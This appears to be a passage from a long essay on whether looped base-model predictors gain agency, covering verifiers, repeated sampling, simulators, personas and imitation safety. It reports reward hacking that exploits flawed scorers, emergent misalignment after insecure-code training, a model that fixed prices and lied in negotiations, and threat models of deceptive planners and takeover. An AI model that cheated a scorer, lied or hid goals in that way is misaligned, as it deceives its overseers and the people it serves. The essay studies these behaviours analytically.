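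In general, if the verifier accepts a fraction t of right answers and a fraction f of wrong ones, then among accepted answers

right : wrong = p·t : (1 − p)·f.

Selection multiplies the odds of a right answer by t/f, which is 20 in this example. The verifier could accept only about one in 900 wrong answers if 90% of accepted answers are to be right. A second check with the same 5% error rate raises the share of right answers from 17% to 80% if the two checks' errors are independent. It doesn't raise the share at all if both checks make the same mistakes.

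The same verifier, which accepts 5% of wrong answers, also becomes less useful as tasks get harder. If the model is right only once in 10,000 attempts, just 0.2% of the answers the verifier accepts are right.

A system's generator-verifier gap is how much better it is at recognizing a good output than at producing one. Without this gap, a model has little to gain from choosing among its own answers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan et al., 2025) uses nearly the same name for a different quantity, coverage minus the accuracy of the answers the verifier picks. That quantity is large when the verifier is bad, whereas a large gap in the sense used here makes selection worthwhile.

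### What a base model already covers

*Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 paper by Bradley Brown and colleagues, made repeated sampling popular. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real programming problems, an open model solved 15.9% with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts each, counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. The model had already been trained to follow instructions, so this was not a test of a pure predictor.

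Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used coverage to ask what reward training adds to a base model. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning in which an automatic check rewarded correct answers. With one answer per problem, the reward-trained models did better. When the number of answers reached the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. With 128 answers per problem, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the Minerva benchmark than its reward-trained version. In another test, one model's single-answer accuracy on its training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while its coverage with 256 answers fell. (Only the mathematics runs started from base models. The programming and image runs started from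 instruction-tuned ones.)

Coverage also counts lucky guesses. Some of the problems come from the AIME, an American school competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random 256 times would hit the right number 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved seven problems with an accuracy below 5%. The researchers set one aside as ambiguous and found valid reasoning for five of the other six. The reward-trained model had valid reasoning for four of six. The samples are tiny, but the results don't suggest that guessing explains the base model's advantage.

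In October 2026, Zhang, Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models on 120 AIME problems (*What RL Brings to Reasoning*). The table gives the share of problems with at least one right answer.

| Model | 1 answer | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3% | 20.8% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, reward-trained | 19.8% | 29.6% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
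| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8% | 27.3% | 38.6% | 50.2% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, reward-trained | 28.3% | 42.6% | 50.1% | 57.4% | 66.8% |

The base models caught up with the reward-trained models but barely surpassed them. In the first two columns, four attempts by a base model, with a perfect verifier, did about as well as one attempt by its reward-trained version. This supports premise 1, because it means that for problems like these, a base model contains the needed knowledge in a form that a loop could use. But coverage requires an answer key, so anyone who could select outputs this way would already have the answers and wouldn't need the model.

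*Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that, for three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, reward training kept a wide lead as the number of answers grew. But those tests stopped at sixteen answers, where the reward-trained models in the table are also well ahead, so these results don't contradict the later crossing.

Yue and colleagues concluded that current reward training finds no new ways to reason and only makes existing ones more frequent. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues complicates this conclusion. They generated text with the smaller base model, but used the reward-trained model's top choice for the next token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens. With one answer per problem, the mixture scored 18.4%, against 10.0% for the base model and 19.3% for the reward-trained one in the same run. With 256 answers, it solved 67.5%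 of the problems, more than the reward-trained model. A small number of token choices accounted for most of the improvement, and the base model seldom made them unaided.

### Selecting by the model's own probabilities

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to improve the output of base models without an answer key, a verifier or further training. Their code selects text by the probability the model itself assigns to it.

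The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The code picks a random point in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after that point, and compares the two versions. It keeps the new version if it is sufficiently probable, and sometimes even if it is less probable than the old one. After ten such rewrites, the model writes the next block. With enough rewrites, this acceptance rule would make each text appear with a probability proportional to the fourth power of its original probability. A text that was twice as probable as another would become sixteen times as probable.

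A common shortcut is to lower the temperature, a setting that makes the model favour its likeliest next token more strongly, but this sharpens each choice separately rather than the whole output. Suppose a model can write three solutions. One starts with algebra and has a probability of 44%, and two start with a diagram and have 28% each. Squaring the probabilities of the first step gives algebra a weight of 0.19 and the diagram 0.31, so the model usually starts with a diagram. Squaring the probabilities of whole solutions takes account of where each first step leads. It gives algebra 0.19 and the two diagram solutions 0.16 together, so algebra is more likely.

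The base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.6% of MATH500, a set of competition problems, with ordinary sampling. A low temperature raised this to 69.0%, Karan and Du's method to 74.8%, and reinforcement learning to 78.5%. Most of the method's improvement therefore came from the temperature setting, which needs no extra computation, while the rewriting generated about nine times as many tokens. On the programming problems of HumanEval, the same model scored 57.3% with their method and 53.7% with reinforcement learning. The method's largest wins over reinforcement learning were on a third model, an instruction-tuned one that reinforcement learning had made worse at programming.

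*Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy with a method that runs 7 to 40 times faster, so the computation required may not matter much. Zhang and colleagues found a more serious limit when they tried the original method on harder problems. On MATH-500 it added two to four points over sampling at an already reduced temperature. On the AIME it gave no consistent improvement over ordinary sampling. The share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Repetition is a natural failure because the model gives high probability to text that is easy to predict, such as a sentence that has already appeared three times, whether or not that text is correct.

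Simple rules did not replace the training either. Reward-trained models often write "Wait" before checking a step, so Zhang and colleagues added code that forced the base model to write "Wait" where such a check seemed likely. Accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. Forcing every answer to start with "Alright", the reward-trained model's usual first word, raised it from 10.0% to 13.2%. These few lines of scaffold code recovered about a third of the training's benefit, but Zhang and colleagues had to study the reward-trained model to know which word to use.

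### Models that check answers

A loop can also have a model judge an answer. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues reported discouraging results in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, where models reviewed and revised their answers without any hint about whether the answers were wrong. GPT-4's accuracy on school-level word problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of revision, because it made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. Some earlier successes had depended on code that used the answer key to stop the revisions once the answer was right.

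*Mind the Gap* (Song et al., 2024) measured how much a model's outputs improve when code filters them by the model's own judgement. The improvement tended to grow with the computation used to train the model on text, but there was little or none on factual questions. This makes sense because a model that has mistakenly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will write "Sydney" and then approve it. A model can check a calculation, however, by redoing each step or substituting the result into the original equation.

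Saad-Falcon and colleagues combined 33 weak verifiers in a system called Weaver. Some were reward models, which score answers, and others were language models prompted to act as judges. Weaver converts the scores into yes-or-no votes, discards unreliable verifiers and gives the rest different weights. It has correct labels for only 1% of the questions, so it estimates each verifier's reliability mainly from how often the verifiers agree. If their errors are unrelated, two bad verifiers will agree only by chance, and frequent agreement suggests that both are detecting correct answers. The estimate goes wrong if many verifiers share a bias, such as preferring long answers.

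An instruction-tuned model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote a hundred answers to each question in four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The average accuracy depended heavily on how the code chose among them:

| Choice | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The first answer | 68.4% |
| The model checks its own answers | 66.9% |
| The most common answer | 72.2% |
| Unweighted average of ten reward models | 69.1% |
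| Weaver | 87.7% |
| An answer key (coverage) | 91.9% |

The second row shows the same disappointing result as in 2023. Weaver, by contrast, obtained 82% of the improvement that an answer key would have given. This is impressive, but three of the four tests are multiple choice, so a verifier often only has to pick the right letter from a short list. Some of the verifiers are also as large as the generator and add knowledge of their own. The result therefore supports selection by a group of models more than a single predictor checking itself. Weaver had trouble on AIMO 2024, a harder set of mathematics problems, because so few of the hundred answers were right, as the arithmetic above suggests.

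Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, used the newest reward-trained models available in December 2025. In each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The examples are an imperfect verifier because a wrong rule can fit all of them but still fail on the new grid. Land's program collected up to 29 solutions from three companies' models, giving them the puzzle as text or as a picture, or asking them for code. Three judges, all OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then read all the solutions side by side with the reasoning behind them. Each judge picked the two it rated best, and the program submitted the two grids with the most points.

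It scored 72.9% on puzzles that Land had never seen, while the next system on the leaderboard at the time scored 54.2%. It cost \$39 per puzzle, while GPT-5.2 alone scored 52.9% at \$1.90 per puzzle. On the public puzzles, the judges solved only 7 more of the 167 test grids than a majority vote would have, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the number and variety of the solutions. The judges could also build a new grid from parts of several solutions, which goes beyond selection.

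Land had earlier tried a judge that scored whether each solution's reasoning was logical, but it failed because wrong solutions were often logical too. Newer single models have narrowed the lead at a fraction of the cost.

### AlphaEvolve

Selection works best when an ordinary program can compute the score. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, applies this kind of selection to mathematics. The system evolves a population of programs, as in the last of the four loops compared earlier. Each program encodes a possible solution, and the user typically writes the evaluator that scores it. For example, if the task is to pack as many circles as possible into a square, the evaluator could run the program, check that no circles overlap, and count them.

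In 2025 DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The method Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs 49. An algorithm like this is well suited to selection because anyone can expand the formulas and confirm that they give the right product, no matter how many thousands of attempts failed first.

The ability doesn't seem to depend on a particular model. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open system, built on the same principle, that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. But someone still has to write a good evaluator, and *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions. This matters for premise 4 because, although the loop is short, most of the work may go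 into writing the scoring function. AlphaEvolve's results are also limited evidence about pure predictors, since DeepMind used its Gemini models, which have had reward training.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Optimism about selection often rests on the idea that recognizing a good answer is generally easier than finding one. Factoring 8,051 by trying the primes in order takes 23 divisions, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. Programs such as Lean check formal proofs step by step, including proofs that took mathematicians years to find. Programmers can often test in a second whether code does what they wanted on a given input.

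John Wentworth disputed the generalization in a 2022 post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He argued that the intuition that checking is easier than finding comes from NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The intuition holds for those problems, but that is no evidence that it holds for others. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one, such as a program that prints "hello", but no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

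The counterexample is correct, but a verifier doesn't have to handle every possible program. It can accept only programs that are easy to check, such as those whose loops all repeat a fixed number of times. This makes checking feasible again, though the verifier will reject some good answers. The same method works for mathematics if the verifier accepts only formal proofs. It doesn't work where nobody has a form of answer that can be checked. For example, a security reviewer can exploit a reported hole in a program to confirm that it exists, but can't as easily confirm that no other holes remain.

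Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed this difference in their 2021 conversation. Yudkowsky thought that a system with many shallow patterns and a very deep search might conceivably prove the ABC conjecture, a famous open problem in number theory, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. He said that if a machine-readable proof could save the world, he would want to try this approach. He expected science to be much harder. Ngo guessed that this was because people have to understand and judge scientific results, whereas a machine can check a proof. Yudkowsky agreed that this was one factor, and added that science requires hypotheses about the real world, and often experiments, so the system has to search for actions with particular consequences.

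Ngo replied that modelling the real world is a matter of degree, with some physics very close to pure mathematics. How well a verifier works also seems to be a matter of degree, since a claim about existing collider data is easier to check than a claim about what a new drug will do to patients over ten years. But the conversation suggests a problem for premise 2, because selection is most reliable in formal domains, where a wrong answer does little harm, and least reliable for plans in the open world, which worry safety researchers most.

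### How strong selection finds the verifier's errors

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) was an early reply to enthusiasm for repeated sampling. Unit tests check a program on a limited number of inputs, so they sometimes pass wrong programs. The paper compared the usual tests of two programming benchmarks with more thorough ones. Of the programs that passed the usual tests, a larger share were wrong when they came from weaker models. No number of attempts could bring a weak model up to the single-attempt accuracy of a sufficiently strong one. When a wrong program did more harm than no program, the best number of attempts could be fewer than ten. Later systems such as Weaver improved the verifiers but didn't remove this limit.

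With a verifier that only accepts or rejects, more sampling leaves the accuracy of accepted answers unchanged. If the code picks the answer with the highest score, more sampling can lower accuracy. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are right and score 8 out of 10. Another 0.1% are cheats, which exploit a flaw in the scoring and get 10. The rest score below 8. The highest-scoring of N answers is right only if the samples include a right answer and no cheat, which has probability 0.999ᴺ − 0.989ᴺ.

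| Answers drawn | Right | Cheat | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 98.9% |
| 10 | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| 100 | 57% | 10% | 33% |
| 239 | 72% | 21% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 63% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Up to about 240 answers, selection greatly improves the result. Beyond that it replaces right answers with cheats, while the average score keeps rising. Someone who tested the system with ten answers per problem would find one cheat in a hundred runs and might conclude that the scoring is sound. The model needn't intend to cheat for any of this to happen, because it only has to vary its answers. (The planner in the previous section that searched too hard failed in the same way, with a forecast in place of a verifier.)

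Flaws like this are easy to create. Suppose the task is to find a curve that stays above zero everywhere, and the evaluator tests it at a thousand evenly spaced points. A curve that dips below zero only between these points still passes. If lower curves score higher, such dips also improve the score, and a system that keeps the best of many thousand curves will probably find them.

Scores used to measure AI have this problem too. METR, a research organization, estimates the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its June 2026 figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a reward-trained model, depend on how METR scores cheating. Reward training adds a complication that a looped predictor lacks. If a flawed verifier supplied the rewards, training may already have made cheating more common, so even a single attempt can contain a cheat.

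### Which tasks benefit

Running a predictor in a loop with a verifier adds capability when right answers are not too rare and the verifier's false positives are much rarer than right answers. When false positives are more common than right answers, most of what the loop returns is wrong.

| Task | Verifier | What can pass wrongly | Effect of more samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a formal theorem | Proof checker | A proof of a statement that isn't quite what people meant | Large gains |
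| Find a mathematical object, such as a packing | Program that computes its score | Objects that exploit rounding or missing constraints | Large gains if the evaluator is tight |
| Write a program | Unit tests | Code that fails on untested inputs | Gains up to a limit set by the tests |
| Answer a science question | Other models | Plausible but wrong reasoning | Depends on the judges |
| Plan a company or a political campaign | A person or model who reads the plan | Persuasive plans that would fail | Probably more persuasive plans, not necessarily better ones |

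The evidence is good for the first four rows but weak for the last, because nobody can test business plans by running a thousand companies. The evidence for base models alone is mostly about mathematics. The last row also includes most of the goals that make the nearness claim alarming. A base model may produce an excellent plan once in a million samples, but a verifier would need an error rate well under one in a million to pick it out.

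Checking each step, as in the twenty-step task, can also help here. A verifier that is useless for whole plans may be adequate for single steps, as long as it is clear whether a step succeeded.

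## Goal-directed behaviour copied from human text

A looped base model can pursue a goal even if no code ranks its options, because it learned from text full of people pursuing goals. This is borrowed agency, the first of Christiano's five routes. Suppose a program gives a base model this log:

```
Maria found a dog in the park and wants to get it home tonight.
Each line shows what she did and what happened.
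Search: lost dog Riverside Park -> no notices
```

Suppose a program has the model continue a log of a woman's attempts to return a lost dog. The model writes only the next action, and the program carries it out and adds the real result to the log. The model might write "Message to the vet on Mill Road: can you scan a dog for a microchip?" The program sends the message, the vet replies that the practice has closed for the day, and the program adds the reply. People in such texts don't usually give up when they find the vet closed, so the model may well write a message to the animal shelter next.

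In each round, the model gives high probability to actions that fit what Maria seems to want, and the scaffold carries out one of them. The result is added to the text, and the model continues writing the same character. The code never compares two options. The choosing happened earlier, when people picked actions for their consequences and somebody wrote down what they did. Similarly, the chess network that learned from Stockfish's evaluations used the results of Stockfish's search.

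The goal and the persistence both come from the character. If the first line says that Maria wants to keep the dog, the same model will probably have her search for dog food. If it says she gives up easily, the log may end after the first closed door.

### What a predictor infers about an author

Andreas (2022) claims in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a language model, while predicting text, sometimes forms a rough internal representation of what the author believes, wants and intends. He also claims that this representation influences what the model writes, much as an author's own intentions would.

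Andreas tested this on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, another third believed a different set, and the rest believed both sets, contradictions included. Each article contained ten statements by one unnamed author. Andreas trained a small network to predict the text of 10,000 such articles, then had it write new ones. Of these, 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% the second and 36% only the third. After five statements, a simple classifier identified the kind of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When he set the initial state to the average for the first kind, the network wrote that kind's statements 89% of the time.

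The network has no consistent beliefs of its own, since one article can contradict the next. Andreas concludes that it isn't an agent of any of the three kinds, but that it is easy to make it act like one.

He also reports a case with real text, in which the network was again a pure predictor. In 2017 OpenAI researchers trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, and predicted good or bad ratings with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or hostile reviews.

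The evidence about goals comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of a model's answers were truthful. A prompt that attributed the answers to a Professor Smith, who had thought carefully, raised this to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. None of the prompts contained information about the questions, so the model already had some of the right answers, and the prompt affected whose answers it predicted. This supports premise 1 but shows its limits, because 42% of the answers were still wrong with the best prompt.

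Andreas doubted that language models could become robust agents without new techniques. A network does a fixed amount of computation for each token, while planning algorithms search for as long as the problem requires. The models of 2022 could also take in only a few thousand tokens. Scaffolds and longer inputs have since helped with both problems.

### Simulators and role play

In *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer Janus points out that GPT models don't seem to pursue any goal across all contexts, yet a prompt can make them behave in goal-directed ways. Janus calls the model a simulator and the characters it produces simulacra. The laws of physics govern both a person with plans and a falling rock, but we don't conclude that physics has plans. Similarly, the model that continues Maria's log could also continue a weather report.

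Janus wanted a word for "something that roleplays minus the implication that someone is behind the mask" (quoted in a discussion of *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients*).

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) develops this idea, mostly for base models. It compares the model to an improvising performer who works out the character during the scene. Its example is the game of twenty questions. A chatbot asked to think of an object gives answers consistent with its earlier ones without having settled on an object. If the person gives up and has it generate the final answer several times, it may name a different object each time. Goals can be just as unsettled. If the first line of the log leaves open whether Maria wants to return the dog or keep it, she may try to return it in one run and keep it in the next.

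Shanahan and colleagues deny that the simulator has any agency of its own, but they say the distinction between playing an agent and being one starts to look moot once the model can send email. The animal shelter receives Maria's message whether or not anything wanted to send it. They also expect that a suitable prompt will get a model to play a familiar science-fiction role, the AI that attacks people to protect itself.

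In *Janus simulators*, Scott Alexander considers the answer that a pure simulator is nothing to worry about, but one trained to simulate an agent can be dangerous. He notes that a person who had to predict the text of a manuscript in Oxford might call the librarian, but GPT doesn't consider doing this. This is a good reason to think that prediction itself isn't goal-directed. It is less reassuring about a simulator in a loop, because a prompt can make it simulate an agent without further training.

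### How later training settles the character

Companies that sell an assistant want it to play the same character every time. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that training on text teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training mostly selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic's shorter version for the public, *Persona selection model*, says that before this later training the Assistant is "pure roleplay".

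The best evidence for the persona account is that narrow training can change a model's behaviour more broadly. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, and found that it also began to express a wish to harm people. This is puzzling if training only teaches habits. On the persona account, each training example is evidence about the sort of character who would respond that way, and somebody who slips security holes into other people's programs is more likely to be malicious. If so, the effect should disappear when the requests ask for insecure code, since a helpful assistant would then write it too. Experiments in 2025 confirmed this prediction.

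Measurements inside models support the same conclusion. In another 2025 experiment, researchers found an internal feature in GPT-4o that strongly controlled this spreading misbehaviour and also responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Researchers also found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. This direction already exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful professionals. Even so, Anthropic's *Assistant axis* says that the people who shape the Assistant don't fully know who it is.

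If this account is right, agents built on reward-trained models still get part of their agency from human text. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour from scratch, as it did in Go, so more reinforcement learning could make the account less accurate. They had not noticed the account becoming less accurate in 2025, although companies greatly increased this kind of training that year.

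### Treating its own moves as evidence

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways that copying an expert's behaviour can fail to produce an expert, even if the predictor is perfect.

The first failure, which other researchers had described earlier, arises when the people in the data knew something that the data leave out. For example, a trader with private information might buy only before prices rise and sell only before they fall. A model trained on these trades, but not on the private information, learns correctly that a profit follows each of the trader's trades. When the model generates trades itself, it can only guess whether to buy or sell, so half of its trades lose money. It still predicts a profit each time, because it treats its own purchase as a sign that somebody knew the price would rise.

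The same thing can happen in text. If a model has to name who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell", the name then appears in the text as if the writer had known it. The model builds on the guess in later sentences and becomes more committed to it.

Douglas and colleagues tested this with a padlock that has fifteen switches. Ten had the same correct setting in every game, and the correct settings of the other five changed. They trained a small network to predict the moves of experts who always knew the full combination. The network could learn the ten fixed settings but had to guess the rest, and it greatly overestimated the chance that its guesses would open the lock. They then trained it further on its own attempts, with the failures marked as failures. This mostly made its predictions more accurate. By their measure, the gap between its predictions and the truth fell from 1.39 to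 0.18, while its success rate at opening the lock rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. A network that started from random moves instead of expert games had a success rate of 0.05%.

A scaffold that adds "the lock is still shut" to the log helps in a different way, by including the failure in the model's input. But a model trained only on experts' successes has no examples of what people do after a wrong guess. Ordinary text contains many such examples, so a language model may handle failure better than the padlock network.

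### Expecting a weaker player to take over

The second failure concerns future moves. Suppose a game has two openings. Opening A wins 90% of games if an expert plays the rest of the game and 10% otherwise, while opening B wins 60% whoever plays. A model has learned from many games, half of them played by experts, and both kinds of player chose A half the time. At the start of a new game, the model has no evidence of which kind of player it is continuing. Its estimated win rate for A is therefore ½ × 90% + ½ × 10% = 50%, so it picks B.

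This is correct for the players in the data but wrong for the model's own play. Suppose the model is prompted to continue a game that the player won. An expert played in nine in ten of the winning games that opened with A, so after A the model would play like an expert 90% of the time and win 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82% of its games. It avoids the better opening because it predicts that a less able player will make the later moves.

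Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. In their card-game example, a model trained on random players would win every time if it started with a diamond, but it starts with one in only a third of games.

In the opening example, a prompt can fix the problem if it implies a more than 62.5% chance that the player is an expert, since A then looks better than B. The scaffold can also fix it by having the model play out a few hundred games from each opening and counting the wins. This is the kind of search that borrowed agency was supposed to make unnecessary. Douglas and colleagues instead retrain the model on the games it won. In the example, successive rounds of retraining raise the share of games in which it opens with A from 45% to 53%, then 63%, then 72%. They prove that repeating this leads to the best possible play if the model gave every move some chance at the start.

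They tried it on noughts and crosses, with a network trained on all 255,168 possible games. The network scored 0.57 when it went first against an opponent that moved at random, counting a draw as half a win. Conditioning it on winning raised the score to 0.71, and two rounds of retraining on its own games raised it to 0.83. Its score when it went second also rose, from 0.62 to 0.68, although it had always gone first in the retraining games. Their measure of incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63. Their theory guarantees a fall only in the long run, and these results don't confirm that reduced incoherence caused the better scores.

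These experiments used tiny networks in simple games, and Douglas and colleagues leave tests on full-scale language models to later work. They suggest that both failures should fade when developers train a model on its own outputs, as most developers of assistants do. Base models haven't had this training, which may be one reason they perform poorly when simply run in a loop.

### Whether imitation stops at human level

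The usual argument for a ceiling on a base model's abilities is that the model improves by predicting more accurately what people write, mistakes included. A larger model therefore gets closer to the abilities of the people in its data but doesn't exceed them. Prompting it for the physics of the year 2200 doesn't help much, because nearly all the existing text on that subject is fiction.

But an imitator can beat the people it imitates in several ways. The simplest is to leave out their individual mistakes. Suppose that in every position of a game, 60% of players find the right move and the rest make different mistakes. A model that always plays the most common move would make no mistakes, even though every player in its data makes some. In 2024, Edwin Zhang and colleagues reported such an effect in chess. Their model, trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, reached a rating of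 about 1,500 when they made it favour the moves it gave the highest probability.

This works only if people's mistakes differ. On TruthfulQA, where most people online get each question wrong in the same way, larger models were wrong more often than smaller ones.

Prompting a predictor for success can also make it perform better than the average of its data. The noughts-and-crosses network did this when the prompt specified a win, before any retraining. But it needed data that recorded who had won, and few texts about starting a company reliably label whether the company succeeded.

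A model can also have broader knowledge than any one author, since nobody has read more than a tiny fraction of its training data. And predicting a text is sometimes harder than writing it. A person can easily write "8,051 = 83 × 97" by multiplying the two primes, but a model must factor 8,051 to predict the right-hand side.

The ceiling applies to an imitator's typical output, and prompting or selection can raise results above it. Most of the evidence that imitators can outperform people comes from games, and a gain of 500 points over weak chess players still leaves a model far below the best players. This evidence gives little reason to expect copied goal-directed behaviour alone to produce plans far better than any in the data.

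### The case that imitators are safe

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, by Cohen and Hutter, argues that an AI trained to imitate people probably wouldn't cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with that control would accept human extinction. An AI that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person, so a well-trained imitator is unlikely to do this. The paper also answers six opposing arguments by Yudkowsky, Christiano, Branwen and the AI researchers David Krueger and Evan Hubinger.

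| Origin | Argument that an imitator could be deadly | Cohen and Hutter's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Good prediction requires decisions about where to direct attention, so a goal-seeking part develops and seizes resources to predict better | This part has only ever affected the computation around it, so the simplest model of its actions leaves out the outside world |
| Christiano, 2016 | One explanation of the data is that intelligent beings are broadcasting them and will insert a harmful mistake at the right moment | The same explanation without the beings is simpler |
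| Krueger, 2019 | "Achieve X in the best way" is often simpler than "achieve X as a person would", so the imitator learns the first | People's behaviour is plainly not optimal, and a capable predictor can tell the difference |
| Branwen, 2022 | The model takes its text for the story of an AI that conquers the world, and continues it | A human author doesn't know how to conquer the world, so the character's plan won't work in reality |
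| Yudkowsky, 2023 | To simulate people planning, a model must contain a planner, which will plan to gain control | That planner handles only the problems that imitation requires, and nothing carries out its other plans |
| Hubinger and colleagues, 2019 | A hidden planner imitates people during training to preserve its own aims, and pursues them later | Training would wear away a part that only approves the imitation, and the planner has no reason to model a lasting world |

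Several of these arguments are more tentative than they appear in the table. Christiano calls his possible rather than likely, and Branwen offered his only as plausible enough to discuss. Cohen and Hutter say their reply about training isn't decisive, because it depends on how future networks are designed, and they haven't settled their disagreement with Christiano.

The replies to Branwen and to Yudkowsky's 2023 argument matter most for a looped predictor. A scaffold carries out only the plans that the model writes down as part of its imitation. If the log is about Maria, the scaffold carries out Maria's plans. If the log is about an AI that wants to destroy humanity, the scaffold carries out what a human author would have that AI do. ChaosGPT's few searches and Twitter posts fit this well.

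The argument gets weaker as the scaffold does more selecting. If code keeps the best of a thousand complete plans, a plan that a person would produce once in a trillion attempts is still extremely unlikely to appear. But if the code chooses from up to four tries at each of twenty steps, it can make a particular sequence up to 4²⁰ (about a trillion) times more likely. The full sequence may then look nothing like any person's work, even though each step looks like something a person would do.

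History is also weaker evidence about imitators than about people, because no person has had a million copies working day and night. The argument doesn't cover most agents deployed in 2026. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with reinforcement learners that plan over the long term, which they consider a serious danger.

### When the character and the task disagree

A scaffold states a goal, but a base model treats that statement as ordinary text, which later text can outweigh. Suppose the first line of the log makes Maria twenty times as likely to be determined as half-hearted. Three half-hearted acts follow, each three times as likely to come from a half-hearted person. The odds that she is determined are now 20 to 27, so the model will more often write half-hearted actions for her, even though the goal hasn't changed. A determined person would try harder after a bad start, so one way to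 test how far a system has a goal of its own is to fill its log with poor work and see whether the next step is better.

Marks and colleagues describe several conflicts from 2025 and 2026, nearly all in reward-trained models. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its decisions seemed to get worse when it did. Neither behaviour helped with the assigned task, and both are common in text about people.

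In another test, researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with an unfinished sentence about not revealing its secret goal. The model completed the sentence with paperclips, the stock example in stories about dangerous AI. It then gave the user an ordinary, harmless answer, so the copied goal had no visible effect on the task.

The assigned goal won more clearly when Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated business with instructions to maximize profit. It fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations, which doesn't fit the honest character its developers wanted. (Ruthless traders are common in text too, so this may be a different borrowed character rather than no character at all.)

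The most careful of these tests compares Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its base model. The prompt was a user's message offering two tasks, one that Sonnet 4.5 strongly prefers and one that it strongly dislikes, with a coin toss to decide between them. The message broke off just before the result. In one version, heads meant a probability puzzle and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across fifty versions, it consistently favoured the result that led to its preferred task, while the base model typically gave each side about 50%.

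The words after the break belonged to the user, not the Assistant, and the correct prediction for a fair coin is 50%. So the character established by later training affected a forecast that it should not have influenced. The restaurant loop chooses between options using the model's estimate of the chance that each will work. If a reward-trained model's forecasts favour what its character prefers, the loop may pursue those preferences as well as the goal in its first line.

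## Feedback loops that have no explicit selection step

The program behind Maria's log carried out whatever the model wrote next and never compared options. Loops like this are the hardest cases for premise 3, which says that feedback lets a system correct for disturbances. Because the code has no scoring step, any optimizing has to come from the feedback and the model.

### Tweets and bank transfers

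Alexander Pan (2026), in the dissertation *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, reports experiments that he and several colleagues began publishing in 2024. He says a run shows optimization if the score for its stated objective is higher at the end than at the start. If some harm that the instructions don't mention has also increased, he calls the result in-context reward hacking. Ordinary reward hacking happens during training and changes a model's weights. Here the weights stay fixed, and only the text in the prompt changes. (A score that wandered at random would also end higher in about half of all runs, so the evidence has to come from averages.)

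In the simplest experiment, GPT-4 wrote something like an engaging tweet or a memorable tagline. The code put this into the next prompt, asked for a more engaging or memorable one, and continued for eleven rounds. Each version replaced the one before, even if it was worse. Across 80 test cases, three models acting as judges tended to rate later versions higher, so scores can rise without selection. Nobody outside the loop read the tweets, so the model had no information about their effects either, and asking for "more" was apparently enough to raise the scores.

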